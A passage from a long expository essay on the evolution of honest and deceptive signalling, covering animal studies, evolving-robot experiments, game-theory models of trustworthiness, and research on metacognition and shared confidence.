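Paper wasps are more informative because researchers have faked their signals. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* reports that female *Polistes dominula* with more broken-up black marks on their faces are better fighters, and that rivals avoid them. In an experiment published in 2004, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale altered these marks with paint. Wasps whose altered marks exaggerated their fighting ability received more aggression from rivals.

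The paint doesn't use the wasp's own resources, so her losses from bluffing come from how other wasps treat her. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* cites these studies as evidence that social punishment can keep a signal reliable, and models the incentives involved.

Punishment may not be the whole explanation. The geographic study compared six populations and found that wasps carrying a parasite had patterns that were less broken than those of healthy wasps. The pattern also correlated with body size and temperature. If wasps in poor condition tend to develop less broken patterns, the marks would carry some information even if no wasp punished bluffers. The patterns also differ a lot between populations, so the same pattern may not mean the same thing everywhere.

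### Bluffs that last

Male fiddler crabs have one enormous claw, which they wave at females and use against rivals. A male that loses it grows a replacement that can be about as long but is lighter and weaker. Patricia Backwell and colleagues described this in 2000 as dishonest signalling, because the new claw looks like a better weapon than it is. A rival could test the claw by fighting, but he risks injury if it is strong.

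The crab's bluff is also unusual because it starts with the loss of a claw, which the male doesn't choose. The number of bluffers therefore depends partly on accidents as well as on how well bluffing works. Selection can still affect how the replacement grows, and a long, light claw may keep a male looking strong while taking little energy to grow.

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, lies more actively. It follows animals such as meerkats and gives an alarm call when it sees a predator. Sometimes it also calls when there is no predator, then steals the food they drop as they run for cover. If ignoring a real alarm is, on average, 100 times worse for a meerkat than losing a meal, the meerkat should run whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1%, even though it will lose many meals. If it waits to see whether there is a hawk, it may not have time to escape.

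Animals learn to ignore an alarm call that keeps proving false, but they may still run from a different one. Tom Flower and colleagues reported in 2014 that drongos exploit this by imitating the alarm calls of other species and changing calls when they try to rob the same victim again.

### An experiment with students

Researchers can easily change how much people would lose by lying in a game played for money, which is hard to do with peacocks. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes such a game, played by 196 students in Budapest. In each round, half of the students were senders, and a computer made half of the senders "high-quality" and the rest "low-quality". Senders knew their own type and chose one of two symbols to show a receiver, who then decided whether to give them a resource. A sender who got the resource earned 1,200 forints (a little under €4).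 A receiver earned the same for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. The students played each version of the game for 20 rounds, swapping roles between rounds, and received their earnings from one round chosen at random.

The experimenters varied the price of the symbols in two ways. One was the trade-off, meaning how much more a sender paid for the "strong" symbol than for the weak one. In some games the two symbols cost the same. In others the strong symbol cost every sender 1,500 forints more, which is more than the prize, so no sender could profit by using it. In the remaining games it cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more but high-quality senders only 200 more, so only high-quality senders could profit by using it.

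The games also differed in what a high-quality sender paid to send the strong symbol. He paid 100 forints, paid nothing, or received 100 forints. The trade-off could remain even when he received money. In one game he received 100 forints for the strong symbol but would have received 300 for the weak one.

As trade-off theory predicts, signals were most honest where the strong symbol was relatively cheaper for high-quality senders:

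| Extra price of the strong symbol | Signals that matched the sender's type | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| The same for both types | 56% | 52% |
| Higher for low-quality senders | 71% | 58% |

Receivers did better than guessing only in the last row. The amount honest senders paid made little difference to how often signals matched the sender's type, which was 60% of the time when high-quality senders paid, 57% when the symbol was free and 59% when they were paid to send it. Differences this small could be due to chance.

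The price of honesty varied by only 200 forints, while the trade-off varied by up to 1,500, so a modest effect of price could have gone unnoticed. But the handicap principle rules out free honest signals when interests conflict, and in this experiment free signals were about as honest as costly ones.

Even in the best games, honesty was far from complete. By the last rounds, over 90% of low-quality senders used the weak symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used the strong one. Receivers were also too suspicious. If they had followed the signals, they would have been right 71% of the time instead of 58%. Receivers may have needed more than 20 rounds to learn whom to trust.

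When both symbols had the same price, separate groups seemed to develop their own conventions, with high-quality senders favouring one symbol in half of the groups and the other in the rest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers decided which symbol counted as "strong" in each group after seeing which one high-quality senders had used more, so some difference would have appeared by chance. But receivers' decisions improved slightly over the rounds, which suggests that some of the conventions were real.

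### Cooperation gives deceivers something to take

Animals that help only those who help them back seem to give one another a reason to be honest, but they also give cheats a reason to hide their cheating. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models this. Helping gives a partner a benefit *b* and the helper a loss *c*. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Open cheats never help. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they take a loss *d* to hide it, for example by cheating only when nobody is watching.

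Cooperators mistakenly help open cheats in a fraction *s* of encounters. They fail to recognise a deceiver with probability *q*, so they help deceivers in a fraction q + s − qs of encounters. Suppose receiving help adds b = 1.5 to a player's payoff, giving help subtracts c = 0.5, hiding subtracts d = 0.1, and s = 0.2. In a population of cooperators, everyone gets 1.0 per round, and an open cheat would get only 0.3. If deceivers go unrecognised 80% of the time, cooperators help them in 84% of rounds and they get 1.16. Deceivers therefore spread until there are no cooperators left to fool. They then get −0.1 while open cheats get 0, so deception disappears as well.

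Deception can last in this model only if it works less well as it becomes more common, as would happen if cooperators learned to spot it. McNally and Jackson consider the case where q equals the share of the population that is not deceiving. With the same numbers as before, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Both types get 0.35 per round, while an open cheat would get 0.15. Conditional cooperation keeps out open cheating, but everyone is much worse off than in a population made up only of cooperators.

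McNally and Jackson reasoned that species which cooperate in more ways should deceive more. They compared 24 primate species, from prosimians to apes, and scored each from 0 to 3 for whether its members form coalitions, share food and help care for others' young. To measure deception, they used incidents that primatologists had reported to Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, along with later reports. An incident counted if an animal used a normal behaviour in a way likely to mislead another animal, to the deceiver's advantage.

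Species with higher cooperation scores had more recorded deception. Each additional kind of cooperation multiplied one plus the expected frequency of deception by about 2.6 among free-living animals, and by about 2 when the data included captive ones. The analysis controlled for relatedness between species, neocortex size relative to the rest of the brain, and the number of papers published about each species. Neocortex size had no significant effect of its own, although an earlier study had found that species with a larger neocortex deceive more.

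McNally and Jackson warn that nearly all the records are anecdotes, open to conscious and unconscious bias, and call their comparison initial support rather than an authoritative test. Counting papers partly corrects for differences in research attention, but observers may still notice deception more easily in species with busy social lives. The comparison also cannot show that cooperation came first. The model is the stronger part of the argument because it explains why checking on partners would favour better disguises. It doesn't require deception to be intentional, and McNally and Jackson think that deliberate deception is probably very rare in other species.

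### Robots that guide or mislead one another

Experiments with evolving robots let researchers control how much individuals gain from one another's success and watch signals develop from nothing. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, used small robots with tracks, a camera with a 360-degree view and a ring that could light up blue. They ran the evolution in a detailed physical simulation and later put evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved the same way.

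Groups of ten robots searched a three-metre-square arena for food. The food and a poison source both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it reached the coloured paper underneath. In a one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for each twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost a point for each twentieth of a second at the poison. Shining blue light did not itself lower a robot's score, but the food had room for only eight robots, so a robot that attracted others could be pushed away.

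Each robot's controller was a simple neural network with 30 connections, and its genome set the strength of each connection. The first genomes were random, so the robots had no evolved tendency to move towards food or respond to blue light. After ten trials, the researchers selected genomes, then recombined and mutated them to create the next generation. They did this for 500 generations.

The researchers varied two conditions. Each group had ten robots, either all identical or all unrelated. In each population, the next generation's genomes came either from the best 20% of individual robots or from all the robots in the best 20% of groups. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times, along with control runs in which the blue lights didn't work.

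When the robots were identical and selection favoured the best groups, blue light always became an honest signal, but its meaning varied. In 12 of the 20 populations, robots shone near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they shone near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Populations that signalled food scored higher on average, at about 260 compared with 197. Yet none of the populations switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that started shining near the food would have repelled companions that had evolved to avoid blue light, so changing only the signal or only the response made things worse.

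Genetically identical robots evolved informative light signals even when selection acted on individuals, because a robot that helped its neighbours was helping copies of its own genome. Unrelated robots did so when selection acted on whole groups, because a robot's genome could be copied only if its group did well. In both cases, robots that could signal found more food than the controls without lights.

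When the robots were unrelated and selection favoured the best individuals, the robots in all 20 populations instead tended to shine when they were far from the food. In 17 of these populations, robots were still attracted to blue light. They found less food than control robots that couldn't shine.

Attraction to a misleading light is puzzling, since robots that ignored it should have done better. Floreano and colleagues suggested that early robots shone at random, but as they got better at finding food they gathered around it, so there was more blue light there. Following blue light then helped a robot find food, and only after this habit had spread could robots gain by shining elsewhere.

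### Why the information did not vanish

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this explanation by following unrelated robots under individual selection from one generation to the next. To measure how much the light revealed, they divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them from most to least blue. They then recorded how often the food lay in each. If p₁ to p₄ are these proportions, the uncertainty about the food's direction is

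H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

and the information is I = (H_max − H)/H_max, where H_max is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, I is 0. If it is always in the bluest quarter, I is 1.

In one version of the experiment, the robots had to emit light at random half of the time. As they got better at finding food, their light revealed more about its location, simply because they were near it. The robots became attracted to blue light after nine generations.

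In the other version, shining could evolve. Information at first rose in the same way, reaching about 0.12 by generation 16, as it would if the food lay in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others equally often. But a robot that shone while feeding attracted competitors, so selection favoured those that went dark near food. By about generation 50, most of the information had gone, and robots were less likely to shine at the food than at the poison or anywhere else.

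The robots never completely stopped shining their lights near food. After 500 generations the light still carried a little information, and robots were still weakly attracted to it. Mitri, Floreano and Keller explain this by a feedback between senders and receivers. When blue light reliably indicates food, robots are strongly attracted to it, so one that shines while feeding soon draws others. As the light becomes less reliable, robots respond to it less, so shining near food does the sender less harm. Selection against shining becomes too weak to remove the new shiners that mutation keeps producing.

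The direct evidence for this feedback is modest. As expected, selection against shining near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in just 11 of the 20 populations. The variation in the robots' behaviour is also consistent with weak selection. In the last ten generations, about 62% never shone near food, while 11% did so more than half the time.

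Mitri and colleagues also lowered the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots then shone near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but their light revealed just as much about where the food was, because more of the robots were now there. Even a robot that rarely shines reveals something about the food's location if it spends most of its time there. So mutation explains some of the shining but cannot by itself explain the remaining information.

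These results make the earlier experiment less puzzling. An individual robot could still benefit from following the lights if they gave some guidance on average, even though some led nowhere.

Most animals live with others that are neither genetically identical nor unrelated to them, so a further experiment tested intermediate degrees of relatedness. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, formed groups of eight with an average relatedness of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1, and evolved 30 populations at each level, always selecting the best individuals. They measured reliability in nearly the same way as information, but left out moments when a robot could see no blue light. Both reliability and the amount of food the robots found rose with relatedness. Among robots that could not see blue light, relatedness made no significant difference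 to the amount of food found, which suggests that the benefit came through the signals.

How often the robots signalled was a poor guide to how honest they were. The total amount of light they emitted didn't change consistently with relatedness. Populations that emitted more light found more food when the robots were clones, but less when they were unrelated. This matters for fieldwork because biologists often record how frequently animals signal when they can't measure how reliable the signals are.

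The researchers then deducted 0.04 points for every moment a robot shone its light, and found similar links between relatedness, reliability and success. As in the student experiment, penalising everyone for signalling didn't replace a reason to be honest.

### How honesty breaks down

Bacteria lose their signals in much the same conditions as robots, but they don't start to mislead one another. Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Its cells release a signal molecule, and when enough of it builds up, they produce enzymes that break down protein into food. Making the signal and enzymes uses up a cell's resources, but any cell nearby can use the food. A cell can therefore gain by leaving both jobs to its neighbours.

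Popat and colleagues grew each population in ten separate tubes, pooled the tubes, picked new founders and repeated this 20 times, for about 120 generations. Each tube started with one, two or ten founders, and more founders meant lower relatedness. In a tube with one founder, a mutant that made too little enzyme was surrounded mostly by its own descendants, which grew poorly, but in a tube with ten it could use enzyme made by the others. Signalling declined when relatedness was low, as mutants spread that both signalled less and responded less. Theory had predicted that at intermediate relatedness some cells would exaggerate the signal to make others produce more enzyme, but the researchers found no evidence of this.

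They also added artificial signal to populations with one founder per tube, and signalling declined there too, even though the cells were closely related. A cell cannot detect how crowded its surroundings are from a molecule that is always present. So shared interests are not enough to maintain signalling if the signal stops being informative for some other reason.

When interests conflict, honesty breaks down if a sender gains from misleading the receiver and loses too little by doing so. How much a sender gives up to signal does not predict when this will happen. Robots that lost nothing by emitting light signalled honestly among relatives but misleadingly among unrelated competitors. Students were honest when lying would have lost them money, whether or not honesty also lost them money. The wasps suggest that rivals can penalise dishonesty when the sender would otherwise lose too little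 by it.

Dishonesty can go further when receivers have no good alternative to the signal. The robots could search for food themselves, so they paid less attention to blue light as it became less reliable, and misleading others became less rewarding. A meerkat has no such alternative when a hawk may be overhead, so the drongo can keep deceiving it as long as some of the alarms are real.

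## When it pays to have readable intentions

A robot that shines near food reveals where the food is now. A person choosing a business partner wants to know what the partner will do later, when cheating becomes profitable, and that is harder to see. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise, and both of them know it. If the kidnapper could see that the victim was incapable of breaking his word, he could safely free him.

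### A visible conscience

The economist Robert Frank turned this idea into a theory of the moral emotions. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people who need a trustworthy partner will prefer one who blushes. Frank extended the argument in a 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt can stop a person from cheating when he would gain from it, and anger can make him punish a cheat even when punishing isn't worth the trouble. These choices leave him worse off, but the disposition behind them can still benefit him because it changes how others treat him beforehand.

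Suppose that nearly all potential partners are trustworthy. Cooperating pays 3, exploiting a partner pays 4, and an agent whom the partner refuses to deal with gets 1. Someone who calculates afresh each time will cheat once his partner has committed herself, because 4 is more than 3. If partners recognise him as a cheat with probability p, he expects

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p.

A trustworthy agent gets 3, so trustworthiness does better than cheating when p exceeds one third. For example, if partners recognise half of all cheats, a cheat averages 2.5. The threshold is the same gain/(gain + loss) as for the punished deceivers in the Price equation example, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2. But here nobody has to go to the trouble of punishing cheats, because a partner who refuses one is protecting herself. The two also don't have to meet again, as they do when repeated dealings keep signals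 honest.

Readable anger can benefit the angry person without benefiting anyone else. Suppose one person proposes how to split $10 and a second person, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A calculating responder would accept $1. A responder whose temper visibly makes him reject anything below $4 will get $4, but the extra $3 comes out of the proposer's share. If two people with tempers like this each insist on $6, neither gets anything.

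### Agents that others can partly read

The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar argument about rational choice in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared straightforward maximisers, who do whatever serves them best at each moment, with constrained maximisers, who keep agreements with people they expect to do the same. If everyone were transparent, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and exclude straightforward maximisers, but cheating would be the better strategy if everyone were opaque. Gauthier thought that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

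Translucent agents make two kinds of mistake. They sometimes refuse a trustworthy partner, and they sometimes trust a cheat. Let g be the chance that two trustworthy agents trust each other, e the chance that a cheat fools a trustworthy agent, and r the share of the population that is trustworthy. Suppose also that the victim of a cheat gets 0, and that two cheats who meet get 1 each. The average payoffs are then:

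| Type | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 1 + 2rg − (1 − r)e |
| Cheat | 1 + 3re |

Trustworthiness pays when

g/e > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

A readable conscience is most useful where most people already have one. If 90% of the population is trustworthy, trustworthy agents must be about 1.6 times as likely to trust one another as to trust a cheat. That ratio rises to two if half the population is trustworthy, and to six if only 10% is.

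Gauthier concluded that because it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, it is also rational to keep an agreement when the time comes. Many philosophers and game theorists reject that inference, since by then the partner has already chosen and cheating still brings a greater benefit. The evolutionary version of the argument doesn't need the inference, because selection can produce people who feel too guilty to cheat, whether or not acting on the guilt is rational.

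### Why cheats survive

Reading other people takes time and effort, and Frank used this to explain why honest people and cheats coexist. Suppose a trustworthy agent can find out a partner's type for certain, but checking reduces her payoff by 0.2. If the partner is a cheat, checking lets her refuse him and get 1 instead of 0. If he is trustworthy, checking gains her nothing. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when cheats make up more than 20% of the population.

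When fewer than 20% of agents are cheats, nobody checks. A cheat then gets nearly 4 while trustworthy agents get at most 3, so cheats multiply. When more than 20% are cheats, every trustworthy agent checks, cheats get only 1, and their numbers fall. The two types can coexist at 20% cheats, with about 42% of trustworthy agents checking. Everyone then averages 2.4, compared with 3 if there were no cheats. If checking took half as much effort, the share of cheats would fall to 10% and the average payoff would rise to 2.7. Frank's book uses different payoffs, under which three-quarters of the population are honest.

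In this example, trustworthy agents also do worse than cheats if they all check and make up less than 10% of the population. They average 0.8 + 2h, where h is their share of the population, while cheats get 1. They do worse because checking takes effort and they rarely find anyone to cooperate with. Making checking easier lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. Frank's theory is therefore better at explaining how trustworthiness lasts than how it begins.

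### Which preferences spread

Frank and Gauthier both begin with two types of agent, but *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, allows any preferences. Agents meet at random and play a game. Each acts on what he wants, which need not be what raises his fitness. For example, someone might prefer keeping a promise to gaining an extra point. Preferences then spread according to the fitness they bring.

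If agents can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that it gives the players the highest average fitness they could achieve together. In an inefficient population, a new type can act like everyone else when it meets the old types and reach a better outcome when it meets its own kind. It spreads because it gains from meeting its own kind without losing anything when it meets the others.

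If preferences are invisible, they cannot influence how anyone else behaves. Someone with a taste for keeping promises then only misses out on the gains from breaking them. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya show that a stable outcome in this case must be an equilibrium in terms of fitness, meaning that no player could gain fitness by acting differently while the others act the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The only stable outcome is therefore that both cheat.

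They also let agents see a partner's preferences with some probability between 0 and 1. When everyone plays one definite action, the results for full visibility still hold if the probability is almost 1, and those for no visibility mostly hold if it is almost 0. The exception is that even a tiny chance of being seen can upset an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose that helping gives the partner 2 and takes 1 from the helper, and nobody helps. A new type then appears that helps only when it sees that its partner is the same type. When two of this type meet, each has a 1% chance of seeing this, so each gains 0.02 on average from the other's help and loses 0.01 by helping. This small advantage is enough for the type to start spreading.

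In this model, an observer sees either a partner's true preferences or nothing, so honest agents are protected from partners who would fake their preferences. In 2019 the economists Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin dropped this assumption. In their model, agents can evolve greater mental sophistication, which reduces their fitness but lets them deceive less sophisticated partners about what they want and intend. Under fairly mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is then stable only if the gain from exploiting a partner is smaller than the effective fitness loss from deception. The result depends on how much a liar loses, as it does in trade-off theory.

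### Secret handshakes

An agreed signal would be a simpler way to recognise trustworthy partners. The economist Arthur Robson studied this in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). Suppose that everyone cheats and gets a payoff of 1. A few mutants then appear with a new signal, which Robson called the secret handshake. Giving the signal doesn't lower their payoff. They cooperate with anyone who gives it and cheat everyone else. If they make up 5% of the population, they meet each other in one meeting out of 20 and get 3, and they get 1 in the rest. They spread because their average is 1.1, while everyone else still gets 1.

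Then a mimic appears that gives the handshake and cheats everyone. When half the population is genuine handshakers and mimics are still rare, the handshakers average 2.0 and the mimics 2.5. Mimics multiply until no genuine handshakers are left, and everyone gets 1 again. Robson concluded that in a single prisoner's dilemma, a handshake can bring cooperation only temporarily.

The handshake works better if nobody gains by cheating. Suppose everyone drives on the right, which is safe, but everyone would be slightly better off driving on the left. Drivers with a handshake could keep left when they meet each other and right when they meet anyone else. A mimic who gave the signal and then kept right would crash, so mimics gain nothing. Robson also argued that when the same players meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma, handshakes make the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable".

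Mimics don't have to end cooperation, because another group can invent a new handshake. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, modelled the resulting cycle, using signals that can reduce the sender's payoff. They found that as mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. In the later journal version, they claim only that it cooperates a positive fraction of the time. With more frequent mutations, their simulated populations sometimes cooperated for long periods. Populations usually cooperated more when the gain from cheating was small, but in some cases a larger gain led to more cooperation.

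A blush is a more reliable sign of someone's disposition than a handshake only if cheats cannot copy or suppress it. Frank's argument therefore needs something that ties the sign to the disposition, as a frog's body size constrains his croak. Even then, partners can respond only to what they see. In the first worked example, a cheat whom partners recognise 60% of the time gets an average payoff of 2.2. If he improves his act so that they recognise him only 20% of the time, his payoff rises to 3.4, though he is no more trustworthy. He might avoid recognition by controlling his face, or by sincerely believing that he will keep his word.

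*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes choosing a partner as a contest between the judge's ability to discover whether someone is trustworthy and that person's ability to convince the judge that they are. Selection can improve both abilities, so we can't tell from theory alone how often cheats succeed.

### How well people judge strangers

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, calls the belief that people can reliably signal their dispositions the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". He notes that Darwin considered and rejected the idea, and that newspapers are full of successful deceit. But the newspaper reports don't settle the matter, because in the first worked example honesty reaches its break-even point when two cheats in three succeed, so fraud could still be common.

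Binmore also has a rival explanation for cooperation between strangers. Somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, and he thinks they are following habits from everyday life, where they will meet the same people again. He reports that in games where each player can contribute to a common fund, 90% end up contributing nothing once they have had time to learn. This shows that many people adjust to their surroundings, but it is weaker evidence against a readable conscience, because Gauthier's constrained maximisers would also stop contributing once they expected others to contribute nothing.

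Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested people's judgement in an experiment published in 1993. Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, and then each played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They chose privately whether to cooperate and predicted what the others would do. Players cooperated in 74% of their choices. When they predicted that someone would cooperate, they were right 81% of the time. When they predicted that someone would cheat, they were right 57% of the time, although only 26% of choices were to cheat.

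This is clearly better than guessing, but players still missed most of the cheating. Judging by the percentages, they trusted about 89% of those who cooperated with them and 60% of those who cheated them. With the payoffs used above, that isn't quite accurate enough to favour honesty, because cheats would average about 2.3 and trustworthy agents at most 2.2. If the payoff for exploiting a partner were 3.2 instead of 4, trustworthy agents would do better than cheats. So this level of accuracy could support honesty only where the gain from cheating is modest.

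The players may also have been judging their conversation rather than each other's character. If two people disliked each other, each might cheat because they expected the other to. Their predictions would then be accurate even if neither was generally inclined to cheat.

Other experiments give less support to the idea that faces reveal intentions. Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten (2000) had onlookers watch people bargain face to face and guess what the bargainers were keeping private. The onlookers did slightly better than chance, but the offers and the course of the bargaining could explain this without any involuntary signs. Jan Verplaetse and colleagues (2007) showed photographs of players in a prisoner's dilemma to people who could identify cheats better than chance from pictures taken at the moment of decision, but not from neutral portraits. A sign that appears only as someone decides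 to cheat can't help others choose a partner beforehand.

People are also poor at spotting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people correctly judged 54% of statements, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths. If people judged potential partners this badly, they would be at most 1.15 times as likely to trust a trustworthy person as a cheat, well below the 1.5 needed even when nearly everyone is trustworthy. However, most of these studies used brief statements by strangers who had little to lose if caught lying. People choosing a partner for something important can ask more questions, talk to a candidate's former partners and start with a small deal.

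## What self-knowledge is useful for

Judging other people's characters helps someone choose a partner, but the benefit of judging oneself is less obvious. An animal can use a memory to find food without knowing that it has the memory. Selection can favour self-knowledge only if it changes what the organism does or how others treat it. An animal that knows how sure it is could decide better when to act, wait or look for more information. If animals can also tell each other how sure they are, they could combine their judgements.

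### Declining a test

Suppose a monkey takes memory tests in which a right answer earns a treat worth 1 and a wrong answer earns nothing. On half the tests it remembers well and would be right 90% of the time. On the other half it has forgotten and would be right 50% of the time. It can also decline a test and get plain food worth 0.6. If it takes every test, it averages 0.70, and if it declines every test, it gets 0.60. If it can tell whether it remembers, it can decline only the tests on which it has forgotten, and its average rises to 0.75. If the plain food were worth less than 0.5, the monkey should take every test, and if it were worth more than 0.9, the monkey should decline every test, so in either case knowing whether it remembers would be useless.

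In this example, a monkey that chooses well is right on 90% of the tests it accepts but only 70% of the tests it has to take. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, looked for this kind of difference. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. After the wait, before the test appeared, the monkey could sometimes choose between taking the test for a favourite food and declining it for a guaranteed but less desirable food. On other trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they had to take. They also declined more often after longer waits, and declined most of the tests for which Hampton had shown them no picture.

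An animal can also use knowledge of its own ignorance to decide when to search. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter (2001) hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the subject and sometimes not. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans tended to look into the tubes before choosing if they had not seen where the food went, and to choose immediately if they had. Rhesus monkeys behaved the same way in later tests.

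### Whether animals monitor themselves

An animal could pass such tests by learning which trials usually go badly, without monitoring its own mind. Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* illustrates this with a dolphin that J. David Smith and colleagues studied in 1995. The dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one, and the dolphin used it mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz.

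The dolphin may have felt unsure, or it may only have learned that tones in this range seldom earned a reward. It also wavered on difficult trials, so it could have used its wavering as a cue, much as the man who counted his empty bottles learned about his drinking. Or it may have pressed the third paddle because neither of the others attracted it strongly. The last explanation could also apply to the tubes, since an animal that knows where the food is may reach for it before it starts to search.

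Hampton's memory experiment excludes most of these explanations. He used new pictures every day, so the monkeys couldn't learn which pictures were difficult. They also chose before they saw the test, so they couldn't hesitate between the answers or be drawn to one of them. The comparison between accepted and compulsory tests is the most informative result, because an observer could have predicted the other results by noticing a long wait or a missing picture. Hampton thinks introspection is the most likely explanation, but only tentatively, because he reached it by ruling out alternatives and some may remain. For example, a monkey might recognise from its posture that it has been paying attention.

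Later experiments support the basic finding. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) extended it to several new kinds of test. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* found that six monkeys judged their memories accurately both while waiting for the test and at the test. Pigeons have not reliably shown the same ability.

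### How a rat could know that it is probably right

In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (2008), Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues trained rats to sort odours into two categories and made the task harder by using odours closer to the boundary between them. This let them separate confidence from experience with particular stimuli.

Suppose an odour lies at a distance d from the boundary, and the rat perceives this distance with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The rat chooses a category according to the side of the boundary on which its perception falls. The further this perception is from the boundary, the surer the rat should be. The average distances are:

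| True distance, d | How often the rat is right | Perceived distance when right | Perceived distance when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As an odour gets easier to classify, the rat's confidence should rise when it is right and fall when it is wrong. Only a large error in perception can put an easy odour on the wrong side of the boundary between categories, and the perceived odour then seldom lands far past the boundary, so the rat should have little confidence in its choice. For a given odour, a rat that had learned only how often each odour brought a reward would be equally confident whether its choice was right or wrong.

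Kepecs and colleagues found that many neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired in the pattern that models of confidence predict. Learned associations between odours and rewards could not easily explain this pattern. When the reward was delayed, the rats were willing to wait longer if they had reason to be more confident. Waiting times alone would be weaker evidence of confidence, since *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans* reports that rats and humans also spend longer on an option that has been rewarded more often.

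Kepecs and colleagues conclude that a brain can compute confidence with fairly simple operations, and that such estimates may be a basic part of decision-making. In the worked example, the rat already has to register where the odour lies to make a choice, so a measure of confidence arises as a by-product, with almost no extra processing. Selection would then only have to favour using it. But this kind of self-knowledge is narrow, because the rat can estimate whether it is right without knowing anything about how it decided.

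### Pooling judgements

People can also tell each other how sure they are. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested whether this helps. Two people watched two very brief displays of striped patches, and each decided alone which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they discussed it until they reached a joint answer, and then found out whether it was right. The researchers measured sensitivity by how sharply someone's answers changed as the difference in contrast grew. Across 15 pairs of similarly sensitive partners, the joint answers were more sensitive than those of the better partner.

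Of the four models that Bahrami and colleagues compared, only one fitted all their results. In this model, each partner communicates how strong the evidence seems compared with his own random error, and they add these reports together. The two signals add up to s₁ + s₂. The random errors partly cancel, so the combined error is only √2 times as large as one partner's. The pair's sensitivity can therefore reach

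s = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Two people with a sensitivity of 1 can reach 1.41 together. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, they reach only 0.92, so the better partner should decide alone. The weaker partner's reports contain as much random error as the stronger partner's but much less information. Discussion helps only if the weaker partner is at least 41% as sensitive as the stronger one.

To test this limit, the researchers secretly made the display harder to see for one partner on some trials. Discussion then brought no reliable benefit, and most pairs below the limit did worse than their better member. In another experiment, partners learned the right answers but could communicate only their choices. These pairs did no better than their more sensitive member. Discussion still helped a further group who could talk but never learned the right answers. So the benefit came from communicating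 confidence, and partners did not need to find out during the experiment who was more reliable.

Both partners wanted the right answer, so, like Lewis's lookout and listener, they had little reason to mislead each other. But someone who wants to win an argument may benefit from sounding more confident than they are, or from actually being overconfident.

### Learning to describe one's own mind

People who pool their judgements also need to understand each other's expressions of confidence. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same words or number can express very different degrees of uncertainty in different people. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, partners' confidence ratings tend to converge over repeated trials. Convergence can make the ratings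 easier to compare, but it could mislead a pair if the weaker partner only copies the stronger one's confidence.

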